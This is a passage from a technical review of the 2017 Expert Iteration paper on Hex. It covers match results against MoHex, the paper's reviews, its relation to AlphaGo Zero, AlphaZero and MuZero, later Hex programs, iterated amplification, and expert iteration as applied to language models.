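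If the 250-point gap between MoHex 1.0 and MoHex 2.0 also held on 9×9, ExIt's 194-point lead over MoHex 1.0 would leave it about 56 points behind MoHex 2.0, and it would win about 42% of games. The gap was smaller on 11×11 than on 13×13, so it may be smaller still on 9×9, which would make ExIt and MoHex 2.0 close to even. "Competitive" is a fair description of that, but it is a guess from two sets of matches on different boards. The 2017 agent never played MoHex 2.0 in the published results.

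The earlier claim still appears online. The conference website's entry for *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* has the old abstract, which claims that ExIt defeats "the previous state-of-the-art Hex player", although the proceedings print the corrected abstract. An archived copy of the post *Learning From Scratch by Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning* still includes the claim that ExIt beats the best known Hex program in 75% of games. That result is against MoHex 1.0 with 10,000 simulations, the weakest of the three settings.

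### A later agent against MoHex 2.0

A match with MoHex 2.0 did come in 2019, with a different agent. Anthony and colleagues wanted a search that would work in problems where a tree is of little use because the program hardly ever reaches the same position twice. Their method, Policy Gradient Search (PGS), keeps no tree below the first move. It makes a temporary copy of the policy network and trains the copy while it searches:

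1. The program picks a first move with AlphaZero's selection formula, using the original network's policy.
2. The temporary network plays both sides from there, until the sequence of moves is one that the search hasn't tried before.
3. The value network scores the final position between −1 and 1.
4. A REINFORCE update makes the moves in that sequence more or less likely, with the score in place of the game's result.

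After 800 simulations, the temporary network has adapted to the position on the board. The program updates only the last part of the network. This reduces the computation needed for the training step more than a hundredfold, and it also led to stronger play.

The agent trained with PGS as its expert beat MoHex 2.0 by 375 games to 273, using 800 simulations per move to MoHex's 10,000. The two programs played 648 games, four for each of the 162 combinations of opening and colour. The agent scored 57.9%, a lead of 55 Elo, with a 95% interval from about 54% to 62%. Unlike the closest of the 2017 matches, this one is large enough to show which program was better under its conditions.

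This result doesn't settle how the 2017 agent would have done. The newer agent had a much larger network, with 19 residual blocks (groups of layers with a shortcut around each), and its training closely followed AlphaZero's. Its training positions came from the expert's own games rather than the apprentice's, and the network trained on the latest 10 million of them. Value estimates replaced random playouts altogether. The agent played about 2 million games during training. Any of these changes could account for the result.

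The follow-up is more informative about the choice of expert, because it trained agents with three kinds of search in otherwise similar setups. Networks trained with PGS ranked below those trained with tree search but above those trained with plain Monte Carlo search, which simulates games with a fixed policy. The agent trained with plain Monte Carlo search lost to MoHex 2.0 by 540 games to 108. Some of PGS's deficit against tree search may come from the learning rate, which later tests showed was wrong for these networks. The networks trained with PGS and with plain Monte Carlo search were still improving when training stopped.

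This ranking is relevant to the 2017 paper's explanation about opponents. Plain search judges a move by how it does against a single opponent, the current network. Tree search and PGS both adapt the opponent's replies as they go, and both trained better players. That result would be expected if overfitting to one opponent is a real problem, but tree search and PGS are also stronger searches, and a stronger expert should train a stronger apprentice for any number of reasons. PGS does show that REINFORCE can be useful in Hex when it starts with a good network and refines play from one position, whereas in 2017 it had to improve a policy for the whole game.

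### A small and solved board

All of these matches took place on 9×9 boards, where computer searches had determined the winner for every opening by 2013. The hardest opening took 111 days to solve. Hayward and Weninger (2017) report in *Hex 2017* that the Computer Olympiad, then the only annual event with computer Hex tournaments, used 11×11 and 13×13 boards that year. MoHex had won the seven previous Olympiad Hex competitions.

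Because Hex has no draws and each program played both sides of every opening, each held the theoretically winning side in half the games. A perfect player would therefore never score below 50%. If the third match against MoHex 1.0 did have 162 games, ExIt won 90 of them but held the winning side in only 81, so MoHex must have lost at least nine games from the winning side, even with its solver running. By the same reasoning, MoHex 2.0 lost at least 51 of the 324 games in which it held the winning side in 2019. These results don't show how many games ExIt lost from the winning side. Matches against a perfect player would show that, and the 9×9 proofs make such matches possible in principle on that board size.

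Results on a 9×9 board may not carry over to tournament sizes. A 13×13 board has 169 cells rather than 81, so the same number of simulations must cover about twice as many moves, in longer games. MoHex's solver also becomes less useful as the board grows, so it isn't clear which program a larger board would favour. Anthony and colleagues trained a 13×13 network for the 2019 follow-up, and tree search added 269 Elo to it, but they reported no match between it and MoHex.

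## How the paper was received and what was built on it

NeurIPS published three reviews of *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. The reviewers read an early version, which had no value network or match against MoHex. One reviewer liked the idea and the writing, but said that "more solid experiments / analysis" would have made the paper excellent. The reviewer wanted to see sample games and evidence that the search improved along with the network. The published version includes six games against MoHex and plots the ratings of both experts and apprentices.

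The same reviewer objected that the draft treated the network's move probabilities as an "advantage", which in reinforcement learning measures how good a move is relative to the alternatives. The reviewer saw no reason why the two should match and suggested calling the probabilities a policy, the term used in the published formula.

Another reviewer liked the comparison with human thinking and asked for a test of batch against online training, which the published version also added. The reviewer also asked what guarantees that ExIt avoids the faults the draft found in reinforcement learning, such as slow and unstable training. The paper provides no such guarantee. Its evidence is that five training runs in Hex improved steadily and gave similar results.

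The same reviewer raised a more basic limitation, that tree search needs a model of its environment. To look ahead, the program must know what position each move leads to. The rules of Hex provide this information, but a robot handling unfamiliar objects has no such rules. Methods that learn directly from experience don't need a model, and the reviewer thought ExIt gave up that benefit.

### The difference from the first AlphaGo

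The remaining review is two sentences long. Its author couldn't see what separated ExIt from AlphaGo, since both use Monte Carlo tree search.

The difference is in how the networks learn. The 2016 AlphaGo first trained a policy network on 30 million positions to predict human moves, then improved it with REINFORCE. During matches, a tree search used the trained networks to choose moves, which corresponds to building an expert around a network in line 7 of Algorithm 1. But AlphaGo never used that expert to label positions for training a new apprentice, as in lines 5 and 6.

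The reviewer's confusion is understandable, because ExIt's guided search resembles AlphaGo's, and the REINFORCE baseline in the Hex experiments also came from AlphaGo. The more favourable reviewer called ExIt "arguably an improvement" on AlphaGo's search and asked why the experiments didn't use Go. DeepMind had already used the same kind of training in Go, with far more computing power, but didn't publish the results until October 2017.

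### AlphaGo Zero

On 18 October 2017, Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that had learned without human games. It started with an untrained network, played against itself using a search guided by that network, and trained the network to predict the search's moves and the winners of the games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, it was stronger than AlphaGo Master, which had beaten Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player.

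Silver and Hassabis called AlphaGo Zero's training method "a novel form of reinforcement learning" and didn't mention ExIt. According to a footnote in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, DeepMind submitted its AlphaGo Zero paper before Anthony, Tian and Barber posted their first draft in May, but published it afterwards.

Anthony, Tian and Barber describe the two projects as independent. The dates support this for the basic loop, since neither group could have read the other's paper before writing its own. They say they also developed their value network before DeepMind's paper came out, but they published it afterwards, so it is harder to date from the public record. The 2016 AlphaGo already had a value network, so the idea of adding one was not new.

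Their appendix compares the two systems in detail:

| | ExIt in Hex | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Relative training computation | 1 | About 100,000 |
| Policy target | Visit shares | Visit shares |
| Value target | Results of games finished by the apprentice | Results of games played by the expert |
| Training positions | Chosen to be independent | Every position from every game |
| Network | 13 convolutional layers | 79-layer residual network |
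| Evaluation during search | Random playouts, RAVE and a value network | Value network only |
| First expert | Plain tree search | Search guided by an untrained network |
| Root exploration | Usual UCT bonus | Random noise added to the policy |
| New expert | Always adopted | Adopted only if it beats the old one |

The value targets differ because the two programs collect data differently. AlphaGo Zero's expert plays whole games, with a search for every move, so each game supplies a policy target at every position and a result without extra computation. ExIt searches isolated positions, so it uses the much faster apprentice to finish each game.

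Positions from the same game are not independent, but this is tolerable if a program plays enough games. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, played 21 million training games of Go, according to Silver, Hubert and colleagues' 2017 paper *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

The random noise keeps AlphaGo Zero from ignoring a good move just because its network gives it a low probability. Anthony, Tian and Barber relied on UCT, which tries every move at the root at least once, but this is weak protection. If the network gives a move almost no probability and the move loses its first random playout, its UCT score after 10,000 simulations would be 0.05 × √(log 10,000), or about 0.15, with the exploration constant they used (0.05). If another move wins half its simulations, it scores at least 0.5, so the search would never go back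 to the rejected move. RAVE makes this less likely, because it also credits the move when it appears later in other simulations. Anthony, Tian and Barber say they don't know whether noise would have helped in Hex.

They also chose not to test each new expert against the old one, because the matches would have taken too long relative to training and they didn't find them necessary. AlphaGo Zero replaced its best player only when the new one won at least 55% of their games. AlphaZero, which followed within two months, dropped this test and kept updating a single network. It won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Although other things had also changed, the test was evidently not essential.

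AlphaGo Zero's success shows that training a network on searches it guides can keep working at a far larger scale. This was an open question when the Hex run ended with its ratings still rising. The success is little evidence for or against the particular choices in the Hex experiments, since AlphaGo Zero differed in many of them.

### Credit in later papers

DeepMind cited ExIt in the AlphaZero preprint of December 2017, in one sentence near the end of a section on earlier chess and shogi programs. Silver and colleagues wrote that "*AlphaZero*-like policy iteration" had improved on the state of the art in Hex. They named ExIt's method after a system that appeared more than six months after the first ExIt draft. They also repeated the claim about the best Hex programs, which Anthony, Tian and Barber withdrew that same month.

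Other researchers have also explained ExIt by comparing it to AlphaZero. *Single-Agent Optimization Through Policy Iteration Using Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020), which applies this kind of training to a one-player game, introduces AlphaZero first and then presents ExIt as "a similar work". This order is natural because AlphaZero was more famous and much stronger, but it can give readers the false impression that ExIt came second.

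Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) described MuZero, the next program in DeepMind's series, in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. They do not cite the 2017 paper, but they thank Thomas Anthony for discussions.

### Searching without the rules

MuZero is also the best answer so far to the reviewer's objection that tree search needs a model, because it learns one. Its network has three parts. The first turns the current observation, such as a board or a video game screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third outputs a policy and a value for a hidden state. The search can look ahead through hidden states without being given the rules, except for which moves are legal in the current position.

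MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set records for average and median score across 57 Atari games, where earlier methods that planned with a learned model had done poorly.

The reviewer's point still applies in a weaker form, because search helps less when the model is inaccurate. MuZero kept getting stronger in Go when given up to 100 times the search time it had in training, but its Atari scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this was because its model of the Atari games was less accurate.

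They also ran an experiment that resembles the Hex comparison with REINFORCE. On the game Ms. Pac-Man, they replaced MuZero's search-based training with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience without looking ahead. With the same network size and amount of training, the Q-learning version learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. This result, from a different game and against a different method, is further evidence that training on the results of a search helps.

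Online ExIt accumulates labels from older, weaker experts, and either discards them or dilutes them with newer ones. A variant of MuZero called MuZero Reanalyze instead searches old positions again with the latest network. Trained on 200 million frames per game, it reached a median score of 731% of human performance, compared with 431% for the best earlier method given the same amount of play. The extra searches take computing time, so the technique is most useful when new experience is hard to obtain. It would save little in Hex, because the apprentice can generate new positions with very little computation.

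### Later Hex programs and other games

The MoHex developers also added neural networks to their program. MoHex-CNN combined MoHex 2.0's search with a policy network. Gao, Müller and Hayward (2018) then built MoHex-3HNN, described in *Three-Head Neural Network Architecture for Monte Carlo Tree Search*. Its network outputs a policy, a value for the position, and a value for each available move. The move values let the search estimate every position one move ahead from a single network evaluation.

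Cohen-Solal (2020), in *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge*, trained Hex programs through self-play, without built-in Hex strategy. They surpassed MoHex-3HNN on 11×11 and 13×13 boards, the tournament sizes, which the 2017 agent never played on. As in Expert Iteration, the network trains on search results. It learns to predict the values that the search computes for positions throughout its tree rather than a policy, so training doesn't use visit counts.

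In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used Hex to study how training and search can substitute for each other. He trained AlphaZero-style programs on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and found that a program with ten times the training computation could play equally well with about one fifteenth of the search computation. This measures the tradeoff that ExIt relies on, in which the network learns what the search would otherwise have to recompute in every game.

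*BRExIt* (2022) changes how the search models the opponent. Ordinary ExIt looks for moves that hold up against the best replies it can find. This works well against a strong or unknown opponent but can miss chances to exploit a predictable one. BRExIt trains the apprentice to predict a particular opponent's moves as well as its own, and steers the opponent's side of the search towards those predictions. It learned better policies than ExIt against a set of fixed opponents. Anthony, Tian and Barber had credited part of their success to preparing for many possible replies, and BRExIt gives up some of that generality to do better against one known player.

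### Iterated amplification

ExIt also influenced iterated amplification, a proposal for training AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) present it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines those answers into an answer to the original question. The model then learns to produce that answer directly, and the improved model helps with harder questions in the next round.

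In iterated amplification, a person working with several copies of the model is the expert, and the model alone is the apprentice. Christiano and colleagues cite the 2017 paper in their abstract, describing their method as closely related to ExIt except that it has no external reward. The difference matters because in Hex the rules determine who won each simulated game, so a search can show that the move the network rates highest loses. Iterated amplification has no equivalent check. If the person divides a question badly, or the model answers the easier questions wrongly, the next model may learn the mistake.

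### "Expert iteration" in language models

Formal mathematics does have an external check, because a proof assistant such as Lean can verify every step. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) use "expert iteration" to mean alternating between proof search and training. A language model suggests steps, the search tries them in Lean, and successful proofs are added to the training data for the next model. With the same total computation, this solved far more problems than proof search alone. The search still explores a tree, but the model learns from the steps of completed proofs rather than from visit counts.

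In much other work on language models, the term refers to something simpler, with no tree at all:

1. The model writes several answers to each question.
2. A program checks them, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution.
3. The model trains on the answers that passed.
4. The improved model writes new answers, and the process repeats.

The "expert" here is the model plus a filter. If the model π gives answer y to question x with probability π(y|x), and its answers to x pass the check with total probability p, then the expert gives each correct answer with probability π(y|x)/p and never gives a wrong one. It can be much more accurate than the model, but it can't find an answer that the model never writes. If the model's success rate on a question is 1%, 64 attempts have about a 47% chance of including a correct answer. At 0.01%, the chance is about 0.6%, so most such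 questions contribute nothing to training.

This method is also close to REINFORCE, which ExIt was meant to improve on. The loss is the sum of −log π(y|x) over the answers that passed. The first training step on a fresh set of answers therefore has the same direction as a REINFORCE update with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The Hex experiments used −1 instead of 0. Like REINFORCE, the method rewards every step of a successful attempt, including mistakes, whereas ExIt's tree search compares the alternative moves at each position.

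### Putting the search back

Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, keep the tree search and use it to teach language models. They credit the 2017 paper with both the training loop and the visit-count target. Their search experts, one for each of four small board games, are relatives of MuZero that learned through self-play. They then generate training text as follows:

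1. The expert plays both sides of a game from a random opening, running 50 simulations per move.
2. For each position, the program records the chosen move, the visit shares, the estimated values and some of the continuations the search explored.
3. It replays each record in the game and discards any that it can't reproduce.
4. It turns the remaining records into written explanations that compare the chosen move with an alternative and possible replies, and end with the chosen move.

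A fifth of the examples are questions about the position, such as which moves are legal. The whole collection has only about 15,600 examples.

Molfetta and colleagues tried two ways of training a language model on explanations derived from the search. In the simpler one, the model learns to reproduce the explanations. In the other, the model sees only the position and writes its own response, while a frozen teacher model also sees the explanation. At each word of the response, the model learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next word. As in DAgger, the model gets guidance on its own attempts.

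The second method worked better on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model. It raised the model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 24.1 to 36.6, compared with 30.3 for copying the explanations, although the training text contained only board games. On board games outside the training set, the second method increased the model's win rate from 15% to 45%. The 45% figure seems inconsistent with a score of 39.9% in the same table, which counts a draw as half a win and so should be at least as high as the win rate.

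Most of the improvement in mathematics didn't depend on tree search. As a control, Molfetta and colleagues applied the same training method to moves and short explanations from a simple rule-based player, which raised the mathematics average to 33.9. The search therefore accounts for at most 2.7 of the 12.5 points gained. The benefits also varied by model. Qwen3-8B gained 3.1 points with its extended reasoning turned off and 0.1 with it on, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.3.

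The search experts in this work improve through their own ExIt-style loop, but they stay fixed once they start producing training text for the language model, which is the apprentice. Nothing the language model learns goes back into the search, so its training is closer to DAgger than to ExIt.
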